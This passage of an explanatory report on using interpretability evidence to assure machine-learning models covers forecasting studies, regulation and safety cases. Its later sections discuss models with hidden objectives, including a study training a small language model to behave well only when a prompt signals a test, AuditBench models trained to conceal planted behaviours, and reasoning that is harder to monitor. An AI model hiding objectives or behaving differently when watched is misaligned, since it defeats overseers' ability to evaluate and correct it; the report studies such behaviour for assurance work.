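The settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, and weight decay, which is how strongly training shrinks the weights towards zero. The settings alone predicted behaviour better than the model's internals did when the forecaster had data on other models with the same settings. Without such data, the settings were almost useless, but attention was still somewhat informative.

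The method worked less well on English. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turned statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while the wrong rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". They looked for attention heads that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, where both rules gave the same question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences. But the reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so finding the head improved the odds only a little. Not finding it was more informative, since only about 40% of the models without one mostly followed the correct rule.

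Lee and colleagues want claims about models' internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that analyses of attention are none of these. The bracket experiment is a counterexample to the claim about prediction, but only for very small models. The largest had about 153,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues expect similar analyses to be harder in larger models.

Also, the researchers showed only that the forecast worked for new models, not that it would work for another kind of string. The idea of looking for hierarchical heads came from intuition, but they could calculate the 96% only by running the models on the new strings. A seller that has tested 100 versions of its classifier on portable X-rays might use such a forecast for version 101, but the seller would have no success rate to quote for X-rays from a machine that no version has been tested on.

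### A leftover rule

Eighteen of the one-layer models followed the first-symbol rule on new strings, but they couldn't have been using it on familiar ones, where they were at least 99% accurate. The rule would be only about 75% accurate on familiar strings, because it gives the right answer for every string that should get a yes but for only about half of those that should get a no.

Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training. Checking the first bracket is an easy way to start getting answers right, and many one-layer models seemed to go through a stage of doing this. In their account, a model later learns a better method and suppresses the old one, but the suppression fails on unfamiliar strings. All 18 models had been trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts of a network that no longer help. The first-symbol rule appeared in 60% of the one-layer models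 trained without weight decay and in none of those trained with it.

Premise 3 clearly fails here. An auditor who correctly described how one of these models handled familiar strings would still have been wrong about the new ones. If the explanation is right, the auditor could also have disabled the leftover part and seen no change in accuracy on familiar strings. A buyer can at least ask how the developer trained the model and whether its earlier stages relied on simpler rules.

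### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Hierarchical heads predict that a model will follow the nesting rule, but they don't always help it do so. Li and colleagues tested their effect by ablation, forcing every head to give equal weight to all earlier positions. They sorted the models by the heads active on new strings. In some, the heads consistently focused on the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and ablation made these models follow the nesting rule less. In others, the heads focused on those positions only if the string also ended with too many closing brackets. Ablation made these models follow the rule more, so these heads had been hindering the behaviour they predicted.

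Li and colleagues suggest that the second kind of head may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. About a quarter of the heads that were of the second kind on familiar strings switched to the first kind on unfamiliar ones.

The ablations also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on new strings. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. One possible reason is that a model has fewer working backups for a disabled part on unfamiliar inputs. If the clinic's specialist disables part of the classifier and sees no effect on the seller's images, that part could still matter on the clinic's images.

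These forecasts rest on a correlation across a population of models, so they don't depend on the three premises. A doctor can similarly use a symptom for diagnosis without knowing what produces it. The forecasts are useful to someone who has many comparable models, but a clinic with one classifier and no record of similar ones can't tell whether an internal pattern is a good sign.

### Checking the mechanism on each new input

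In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which individual answers a model would get wrong. They mainly tested Llama 3 8B, a language model far larger than the bracket models, on five tasks: checking whether a price falls in a range, completing a sentence with the right name, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction.

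For the price task, earlier research had found that the model checks the price against the lower limit and the upper limit, then combines the results. Huang and colleagues located the activations that carry these intermediate results and tested two ways of using them.

Counterfactual simulation is a form of patching. Suppose a new question asks whether an item priced at 12 lira costs between 5 and 10 lira. The price is above the upper limit, and the model's activations should carry that result. The researchers copy those activations into several older questions that the model had answered correctly with "yes". If the mechanism is working, the answers should change to "no". The score is

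(number of older questions that now get the required answer) / (number of older questions tried)

A low score suggests that the mechanism has broken down on the new question and that the model's answer to it is probably wrong.

Value probing requires fewer resources. The researchers train a probe to read the intermediate result from the same activations, and they treat the probe's uncertainty as a warning. If the activations don't clearly indicate either "above the limit" or "below the limit", the model may be about to make a mistake.

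They compared both methods with the model's own confidence and with an ordinary probe for right and wrong answers, trained on activations at the end of the question. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones in one changed version of each task. For confidence, it gives the result for the best of the confidence measures they tried.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
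|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Instructions, longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed versions tested, but its advantage was much less consistent on familiar questions. On prices in the usual format, the ordinary probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, so a buyer comparing the two warning systems on those questions would have chosen the probe. Changing the currency format reduced the probe's score to 0.63.

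Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a causal role in the model's answers are the most reliable under such changes. This is compatible with the bracket experiment, where a head could predict a rule while working against it, because the two studies made different predictions. Li and colleagues compared many models without examining them on new inputs, whereas Huang and colleagues examined a single model on each new input as it arrived, which tests premise 3 more directly.

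The method requires someone to have already found the mechanism, and it helped less where the mechanism was poorly understood, as with exam questions on unrelated subjects. Finding only part of a mechanism may not be enough. Some early steps strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model completed them whether or not its final answer was right. The researchers also chose changes that made the model less accurate, and tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In ordinary use, where wrong answers may be rare, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

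Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, designed a competition that poses a harder version of this problem, using models that had done well on mathematical olympiad problems. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and can use the model's internals to predict whether the model will still succeed after a specified kind of change, such as different side lengths for a triangle. The organisers planned to use 180 problems and at least eight models, keeping 30 of the problems secret for the final test.

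They tried two simple methods on one 8-billion-parameter model before the competition. A probe of the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both methods' figures are uncertain by several percentage points. The methods are starting points for entrants rather than the best anyone can do, but neither would be accurate enough for an acceptance decision.

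### When a simplified description misleads

The mechanism in premise 1 is always a simplified description of what the model does. One common simplification is to keep only a few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. This makes the activations easier to plot and interpret, and is harmless if the other components are noise.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplifying a model's internal representations changes its behaviour. They trained transformers on bracket strings and on completing computer code, then compared the original models with simplified versions. The two versions agreed more on familiar inputs than on new kinds. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled, and sometimes it did better than the original.

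An auditor who relies on the simplified version might reject a good model if that version does worse than the real model, or approve a bad one if it does better. The second mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the specialist simplifies the clinic's classifier and removes a weak response to black borders along with the noise. The simplified classifier would then work perfectly on uncropped X-rays, although the real one wouldn't.

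A model can also depend on a weak signal. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network trained to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. With only two principal components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature required at least four components.

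An auditor can check for this by testing whether the simplified version agrees with the original on new inputs as well as familiar ones. This doesn't require correct labels, because the auditor only compares the two versions with each other.

### Turning a mechanism into a proof

A mathematical proof can deal with whatever the description leaves out by assuming the worst about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 tiny transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. They wanted to prove a statement of the form

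average accuracy over all possible inputs ≥ b

for as large a b as possible. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can simply try them all. Understanding the mechanism allows a much shorter proof.

The transformers give more attention to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. If the input is 60 and three 59s, the 60 gets about 53% of the attention and the 59s share the rest, so the model favours 60.

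This structure means that one case can settle many others. Take the input 60, 12, 7, 31. Gross and colleagues prove that the model must get it right if it gets right certain simpler inputs made from 60, 31 and at most one of the other two numbers. They therefore need to check only inputs with up to three different numbers. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and allow for the largest error each approximation could cause:

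| Method of proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Consider fewer combinations | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also approximate a minor part of the model | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

All these rows describe the same models, which are right 99.92% of the time. The lower figures show only how much accuracy each proof can guarantee.

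A mistaken explanation can't make such a proof false. If the researchers had misunderstood the mechanism, the unexplained part would have been larger and the worst case worse, so they would have proved a lower figure. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading explanations, since better ones give higher guarantees from shorter proofs. The proof also doesn't need premise 3, because it covers every possible input, whether or not the model uses M on it.

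The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is that small errors add up. Imagine 100 unexplained parts, each of which can shift the model's score by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total will hardly ever exceed 5. But unless a proof can show that they are unrelated, it has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the model will almost always choose it, but a proof that allows for 10 can't show this. In a real network, errors in one part also affect others. Gross and colleagues found that even in a model with one layer, the worst case they had to allow for could be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about what typically happens.

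Another problem for the clinic is that nobody can write down a formula for pneumonia. The proof about the largest number works because anyone can define the right answer and list the inputs. A claim about markers is easier to define, such as the claim that no pattern of pixels in the corner of a given X-ray changes the classifier's answer. Gross and colleagues note that most earlier work on verifying networks proved this kind of local claim, in which the answer stays the same when an input changes within set limits. A proof for a small classifier might therefore be possible, but it would apply to one X-ray at a time.

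### What the clinic could claim

The specialist's finding about cloudy patches doesn't justify any figure for accuracy at the clinic. The assurance case can record it as a finding about the seller's images, but the clinic needs images of its own to support a claim about accuracy there.

If the clinic can supply a few hundred X-rays, the specialist can check whether the classifier uses M on those too. The check doesn't require diagnoses, so it can begin before doctors have confirmed any. The results would be evidence of how often the classifier uses M on X-rays like these. Combined with the radiologists' judgment of M, they give a rough forecast of accuracy. The clinic should replace this forecast with a direct measurement once it has the diagnoses.

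A check like counterfactual simulation could also run once the classifier is in use. The clinic's fourth claim was that staff will notice in time if the evidence stops holding, and a warning whenever M appears to break down would support that claim. But Huang and colleagues tested their method on language models, so someone would first have to show that it works on an X-ray classifier.

Knowing a mechanism is most useful for deciding what to test. Li and colleagues cite an example from 2026, in which Gurnee and colleagues studied how a language model performs a counting task. From the model's attention patterns, they predicted a particular way to mislead it and built an input that did. Similarly, if the classifier's mechanism detects cloudy patches, the clinic could test it on images that show old scars or fluid around the lungs, and on underexposed images. This use doesn't depend on premise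 3. If the specialist is wrong about M, the clinic has wasted a few tests, whereas accepting the classifier because of M could lead it to miss pneumonias.

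## What standards, regulators and developers ask for at present

A seller who put the pneumonia classifier on the market in late 2026 would face many questions about its accuracy but few about how it reaches its answers. Some of what regulators ask for is required by law, and some is official guidance that they encourage firms to follow but don't enforce. Most evidence about how models reach their answers comes from researchers and developers who produce it voluntarily.

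### Required: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, but its duties start at different times. It has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* cites late technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. The National Law Review reports that the duties for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

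If the classifier counts as high-risk, *Article 13* in the European Commission's consolidated text will then require its seller to make it transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use a system, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers may not need to know the model's reasons to do this. For example, a radiologist can interpret a score of 0.7 by knowing that about 70% of patients with that score have pneumonia. The seller's instructions must describe any capability the system has to help explain its output, but only "where applicable".

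The clinic could get more help from another part of the article, which requires the instructions to list any "known or foreseeable" circumstance in which normal use could endanger people's health. If the seller had tested the classifier by swapping markers and found that it relied on them, the seller would have to warn buyers about new markers. The article doesn't oblige the seller to run this test, but if the seller never had, the clinic could still argue that the danger was foreseeable, since researchers have been writing about such markers for years.

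*Article 14* of the European Commission's text, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, object that the article sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. A saliency map could satisfy a lenient reading, even though some popular methods produce much the same map when the network's weights are random. A regulator who read "correctly" more strictly could reject a map that misdescribes the model, but the article contains no test for identifying one.

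In its original wording, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and doesn't mention reasons. It may still offer the best legal basis for a marker swap. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the environment where they operate, and technicians' inconsistent use of markers could well count. A seller who ran the swap to test robustness would also learn something about the classifier's reasons.

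Technical standards are supposed to make wording such as "sufficiently transparent" precise. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, published a non-binding guide to transparency while the European standard on transparency and human oversight was still in development. Until there is a standard, sellers have to interpret the phrase themselves.

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of models that pose a systemic risk, meaning one that could spread widely through the EU, to assess and reduce that risk. They must also evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They can show compliance by following a code of practice until a European standard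 exists, or by other means the Commission finds adequate.

Article 55 doesn't mention internal evidence, but it refers to the "state of the art", so what it requires could change without any change to the law. If analysing activations became a normal part of good evaluation, a developer that left it out might no longer comply.

### Encouraged: model validation in US banks

US bank regulators have long wanted banks to check more than a model's results. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns how developers designed and built the model, including their assumptions and choice of data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks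 whether the model keeps working as customers and markets change.

Suppose a bank's model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 loans, and 206 borrowers default. The bank finds nothing wrong in its outcomes analysis. But a reviewer of conceptual soundness notices that the model gives a lot of weight to the branch where each customer applied. One branch has few defaults because its manager turns away risky applicants before they fill in a form. Applying there predicts a low risk of default only as long as that manager stays, and the bank could not have found this weakness from the model's record of correct predictions.

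For some models, reviewers can assess the theory behind the design. For others, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore choose benchmarking and produce no evidence about its model's reasons. In the example, benchmarking would be a poor substitute for that evidence, because a second model trained on the same loans might also rely on the branch, in which case the two would agree.

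The new guidance is less demanding than the phrase "conceptual soundness" might suggest. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The consultancy Management Solutions notes that the 2011 text had no such threshold. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including these kinds.

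The part on products from outside suppliers is the most relevant to a buyer like the clinic. Suppliers may keep their code, data or methods secret, but the Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for a bank to understand a purchased model's design, conceptual soundness and development data as well as its performance. Validation should normally come before the model's first use. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

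### A safety case with explanations

In medicine, researchers have worked out in detail how explanations could support a safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) examines a neural network that predicts when an intensive care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long increases the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia.

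The researchers based their safety objectives on a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed in 2019 and on guidance from an international forum of device regulators. They found that such frameworks set good objectives but gave too little detail on how to meet them, and suggested explanations as part of the evidence. The top claim of their case is that the network meets the requirement "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", where extubation means removing the tube. Several smaller claims support it:

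| Claim | Main evidence | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of method weighed performance against explainability | Comparison of six methods | Supported |
| Training took account of the safety requirement | Which past patients most influenced a prediction | Partly supported |
| The model relies on clinically sensible inputs | Ranking of inputs by importance | Supported |
| The model doesn't depend too much on one input | Altered versions of one patient's record | Partly supported |
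| The data are suitable | Outside this case study | Open |
| The software is technically correct | Outside this case study | Open |

The network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simpler method that people can often interpret directly. Jia and colleagues would prefer an interpretable model if it performed about as well, but here they chose the network and explained it afterwards.

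For the claim about training, the researchers had to decide whether the training data should include patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours. Doctors may have taken these patients off the ventilator too soon, so their records could teach the network to do the same. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without these patients gave the right answer, which was to continue ventilation.

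They then estimated how each patient in the training data had affected the prediction for this test patient. If L is the network's error on a patient, the effect of giving training patient z slightly more weight on the error for test patient t is

−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) shows how the error on z changes with each of the network's weights, and H describes how the overall training error curves around the trained weights. H⁻¹∇L(z) gives how much extra emphasis on z would shift the weights. Combining it with ∇L(t) and the minus sign gives the shift's effect on the error for the test patient. A positive result means that z made the prediction worse. Of the 15 training patients that worsened the prediction most, three had needed the tube again, so Jia and colleagues left out patients who had needed it again.

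That may have been the right decision, but the evidence for it is thin. They examined one test patient, chosen because the two networks disagreed. Of the 15 most harmful training patients, 12 belonged to the group they kept.

The evidence for the claim about clinically sensible inputs came from DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations for a patient with those for a reference patient and divides the difference in output among the inputs. The most important inputs, averaged over all patients, were the level of sedation, the concentration of oxygen supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of air pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking fitted what clinicians expected and largely matched a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

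This is evidence that the network is right in the expert sense, though an average can hide effects on individual patients. If ethnicity raised the output for half of the patients and lowered it equally for the others, its signed scores would average zero. The ventilator's mode, near the top of the list, may also be a shortcut. Staff choose the mode, and they may switch to one that suits weaning because they already think the patient is nearly ready. The network could then be reproducing their judgment, much as the skin cancer model did when it relied on doctors' ink marks. Clinicians who review the ranking are unlikely to object, because the mode is sensible to consider.

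For the last claim about the model, Jia and colleagues looked for small changes to a patient's record that would reverse the prediction. They took the record of a 78-year-old woman whom the network strongly predicted should stay on the ventilator, and generated three altered versions for which the network predicted the opposite. Each version differed from the original in at least five of the 25 inputs, which they took as a sign that no single input determined the prediction.

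But three examples can't rule out that a smaller change would also have reversed the prediction. The method held inputs such as age and gender fixed to keep the altered records realistic, so it couldn't have revealed a dependence on them. In all three records, the method changed the ventilator's mode and changed the result of a breathing trial from "no result" to "successfully completed". A tester could change only these two inputs in many patients' records to find out how much the network relies on what staff have already decided or tested.

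Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient isn't enough to show robustness, and they mark that part of the case as unfinished. They conclude that explanations are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety. An explanation describes what the model does, and clinicians still have to judge whether the model should be doing it. Their evidence also wouldn't justify using the network on patients, and they say clinical trials will often be necessary for that.

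### An inventory of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu looked at AI governance in general and argue that governments now expect evidence of properties that tests on outputs cannot establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They count 17 of the 21 entries in their inventory as national or international instruments introduced since 2019. The other four are for comparison and include a vetoed Californian bill and AI companies' own safety frameworks.

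For each instrument, they recorded what it requires of developers, what it seems to assume about the model, what evidence it accepts and how much access that evidence involves. They used five levels of access:

1. Behavioural: using the model and observing its outputs.
2. Outside-the-box: also reading documents about the model.
3. Grey-box: some access to internals, such as activations.
4. White-box: full access to the weights, training data and training process.
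5. State-embedded: access that government bodies have by law.

If A is the level that the accepted evidence assumes and V is the level that independent evaluators can normally get, the coding rule is:

- Green: V ≥ A
- Amber: V < A, but special access arrangements could close the gap
- Red: V < A, and evaluators do not have the necessary access at scale

Nine of the 21 entries accept evidence from outputs alone, and another five accept outputs together with documents. Sixteen are Amber and three are Red. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit combined with a questionnaire, is the only one that is even partly Green. Seth and Sankarapu favour it because it is mostly limited to properties that tests on outputs can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

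The inventory's record of what evidence each instrument accepts is more useful than its colours, which don't follow the rule for assigning them. Independent evaluators can normally test a model's outputs, so all nine entries that accept evidence from outputs alone should be Green, but eight are Amber. Article 55 of the AI Act and California's SB-53 have the same level of access, yet one is Amber and the other Red. The United Arab Emirates' strategy is Amber with no level of access. It also dates from 2017, before the period the inventory is meant to cover.

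The colours seem to depend instead on what Seth and Sankarapu think each instrument assumes about the model. SB-53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. From this, Seth and Sankarapu infer that developers must be able to show that a model has no hidden objectives. It is reasonable to think a thorough risk assessment would need this, but they acknowledge that a developer can comply with the law without showing it. Neither SB-53 nor Article 55 mentions hidden objectives.

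The inventory checks only four entries against the primary legal text: Article 55, SB-53, AI Verify and China's interim measures on generative AI. For the rest it relies on secondary sources and official summaries. Its main conclusion still holds when the colours of five debatable entries are changed, but that test keeps the same assumptions about what the instruments expect developers to show. The inventory also leaves out rules for particular industries, such as the bank guidance, where the demand to examine a model's design is more explicit.

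### Voluntary: evaluators and developers

Some AI companies let outside organisations test their models before release. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated more than 30 advanced models in 2024 and 2025. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Nearly all the evidence from these evaluations comes from the models' outputs. The UK institute has had deeper access to some models, but its reports don't usually include internal evidence that others could reproduce. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which outside evaluators would check such evidence.

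Developers can examine their own models' internals at any time. Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6's internals to trace why it gave answers in the wrong language and to check whether it recognised when it was being tested.

A developer can also make a safety case without any claim about a model's reasons. Seth and Sankarapu discuss a proposal for a safety case that rests on controls, which are ways of using the model that limit the risk even if its aims are not what its developers intended. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, such a case is about safe use of AI rather than safe AI. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to combine controls with internal evidence, because controls limit the risk only as long as they work.

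Google DeepMind has become less ambitious about explaining models completely. According to Seth and Sankarapu, its researchers reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on practical tasks, and gave them lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues set out the new approach in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, which favours methods that help with specific problems over attempts to reverse-engineer whole models.

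In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu regarded Anthropic as the exception. They cited its research on auditing models for hidden objectives and sabotage as a sign that internal evidence can already support narrow claims about a model, at least when the developer cooperates. They left open whether outside evaluators could reproduce such results with the access the law gives them.

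## For and against making mechanism-level evidence a requirement

Developers who examine the insides of their models mostly do so by choice. Whether the resulting evidence is useful is a separate question from whether anyone should require it. Even a reliabilist, who asks only that the classifier be right often enough, may want to run a marker swap, but it could still be a mistake to reject every classifier that hasn't been tested this way.

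A requirement has costs that a voluntary test doesn't. Every developer has to pay for the evidence, some sound models fail, and developers start to aim at the test. Leaving that last effect aside for now, let p be the share of models with a serious flaw, d the share of those flaws that the required test catches and cheaper tests miss, and a the share of sound models that it wrongly rejects. If a flawed model does harm H, a sound one brings benefit B, and the test costs C, then the requirement does more good than harm when

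p·d·H > C + (1 − p)·a·B

At the rates assumed for the specialist's audit (p = 10%, d = 60% and a = 10%), the condition becomes 0.06H > C + 0.09B. Even if the audit were free, it would be worth requiring only if a flawed model did more than 1.5 times as much harm as a sound one did good. Checking each alarm before rejecting a model would strengthen the case for the audit by removing most of the 0.09B term. The case would be weaker if marker swaps would have caught the same flaws, because d would then be close to zero.

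### Four forms of requirement

Evidence for a mechanism-level claim can come from constructed inputs as well as from weights and activations. People who argue about requiring it may have any of four rules in mind:

1. Every model needs such evidence, and the evidence must meet a set standard.
2. A model needs it only if its assurance case makes a certain kind of claim, such as that the model has no hidden objective.
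3. A model needs it only if the conditions of use will differ from those of testing.
4. The developer must disclose what it knows about the model's reasons, but there is no pass mark.

Seth and Sankarapu would make the required evidence depend on the claim, because they consider output tests sufficient for some claims but not for claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective.

Disclosure is the mildest rule, but it can reward developers for not testing. If the clinic's seller runs a marker swap and finds a problem, it has to report the problem. A competitor that never ran the swap has nothing to report and looks better. The rule works only if developers also have to list the obvious tests they didn't run.

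### The argument from absence claims

The main argument for requiring internal evidence, as opposed to constructed inputs, concerns absence claims. For hidden objectives, it runs:

1. People should accept some models only if those models have no hidden objective.
2. A model that hides its objective during tests gives the same outputs as a model that has none.
3. Evidence that would be the same either way can't show which is the case.
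4. So tests on outputs can't show that a model has no hidden objective. (This follows from 2 and 3.)
5. Internal evidence can show this.
6. So people should require internal evidence before they accept such models. (This follows from 1, 4 and 5.)

A developer can avoid premise 1 by restricting a model so tightly that even a hostile one could do little harm. This becomes harder as people give the model more freedom.

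Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts premise 2 in mathematical form. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about how a model behaves in every possible situation, and let P_θ(D) be the probability that a test produces the results D if θ is true. The test can't separate the hypotheses if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible D

To behave well only in tests, a model needs some signal that accompanies testing, such as an unusually tidy prompt. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training methods to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply whenever a prompt explicitly signalled a test. The model behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that such models are possible, though not that they are common. Testers could have found the difference by leaving out the explicit signals, which suggests a remedy.

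Premise 2 is exactly true only of a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose the chance of a hidden objective was 10% before testing, and models without one always pass. If a model with a hidden objective also always passes, a clean record leaves the chance at 10%. If it passes half of the time, the chance falls to 5.3%, by the same calculation used earlier for a clean audit, and if it passes one time in ten, the chance falls to 1.1%. The models in AuditBench were far from perfect at concealment. Conversation alone exposed their planted behaviours in more than a third of investigations.

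Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. People who read only what these newer models write will therefore learn less about them than about earlier models, though neither finding shows that the models are hiding anything.

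Premise 5 is true in principle. If two models of the same design would ever respond differently to the same input, their weights must differ somewhere, so a complete reading of the weights would tell them apart. But nobody can make a complete reading. An auditor has a probe's score or a list of features, and a model with a hidden objective that the probe misses can get the same score as a model without one. By premise 3, that score can't rule out a hidden objective either. The auditor needs to know how often the probe misses hidden objectives.

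Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to find out. To measure how well a detector finds strategic deception, they need responses that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so the label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues give three reasons to doubt existing labels:

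- The model may be following a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.
- A model in a fictional scenario may only be playing the role that the prompt gave it.
- A prompt may change what the model believes, so that an apparent lie is sincere.

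These problems also affect methods that don't look inside a model, such as asking it whether it has just lied.

Internal evidence offers a second chance to detect hidden objectives. If tests on outputs miss half of all hidden objectives, and an audit misses half of the rest, a clean result from both lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to 2.7%. But the audit may do worse on exactly the models that pass the other tests. In AuditBench, internal tools stopped helping when models had stronger training in concealment. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that an internal audit is worth having when it matters whether a model has a hidden objective. Neither a clean test record nor a clean audit should be treated as proof that it has none.

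### The pilot

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot, not a legal mandate. They aim to specify it in enough detail for two independent laboratories to carry it out.

The developer starts with a claim of the form "The model reliably Φ in context C". Φ stands for something that an outside evaluator can check on examples the evaluator controls. In their illustration, the model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Along with ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies three lines of evidence, and each has a minimum result:

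| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | The activations reveal whether a prompt calls for the behaviour | AUROC of 0.95 on held-back examples of concealment |
| Activation patching | Disabling certain parts of the model makes it refuse less | An effect of 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| Comparison before and after safety training | The probe's direction or those parts emerged during that training | Any positive change |

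The evaluator or another independent body sets these minimums in advance, and the developer can't negotiate lower ones. The evaluator then reruns the developer's published code in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps the model's weights secret. A fixed limit on computing, such as one day on a single advanced chip, prevents the evaluator from searching until it finds a failure. The evaluator publishes the outcome even if the evidence fails.

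Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller-scale patching feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models above about 400 billion parameters is still infeasible in a sealed environment. Comparing the model with an earlier version is also difficult, because developers may not want to share that version.

Any of three developments over two or three years would make them substantially revise their position:

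- Evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without internal evidence.
- Pilots show that the three lines of evidence identify cleverly misaligned models no better than well-designed tests on outputs.
- Oversight bodies come to accept records of a developer's procedures as sufficient evidence that catastrophic risks are absent.

They would consider their proposal misdirected if two of these happened. AuditBench already provides some data on how internal evidence compares with output tests. They cite it as a sign that internal evidence is workable, but its three most successful tools required no understanding of the model's internals.

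Their illustration also doesn't match their argument. An evaluator can observe whether a model refuses to help with weapons but can't observe a hidden objective, and the pilot excludes claims that nobody can check on examples. Even if the pilot succeeded completely and showed that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, it would leave open whether such evidence can establish that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective.

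### What the thresholds rest on

AUROC, also called AUC, stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of deceptive responses that a probe detects against the share of honest ones that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

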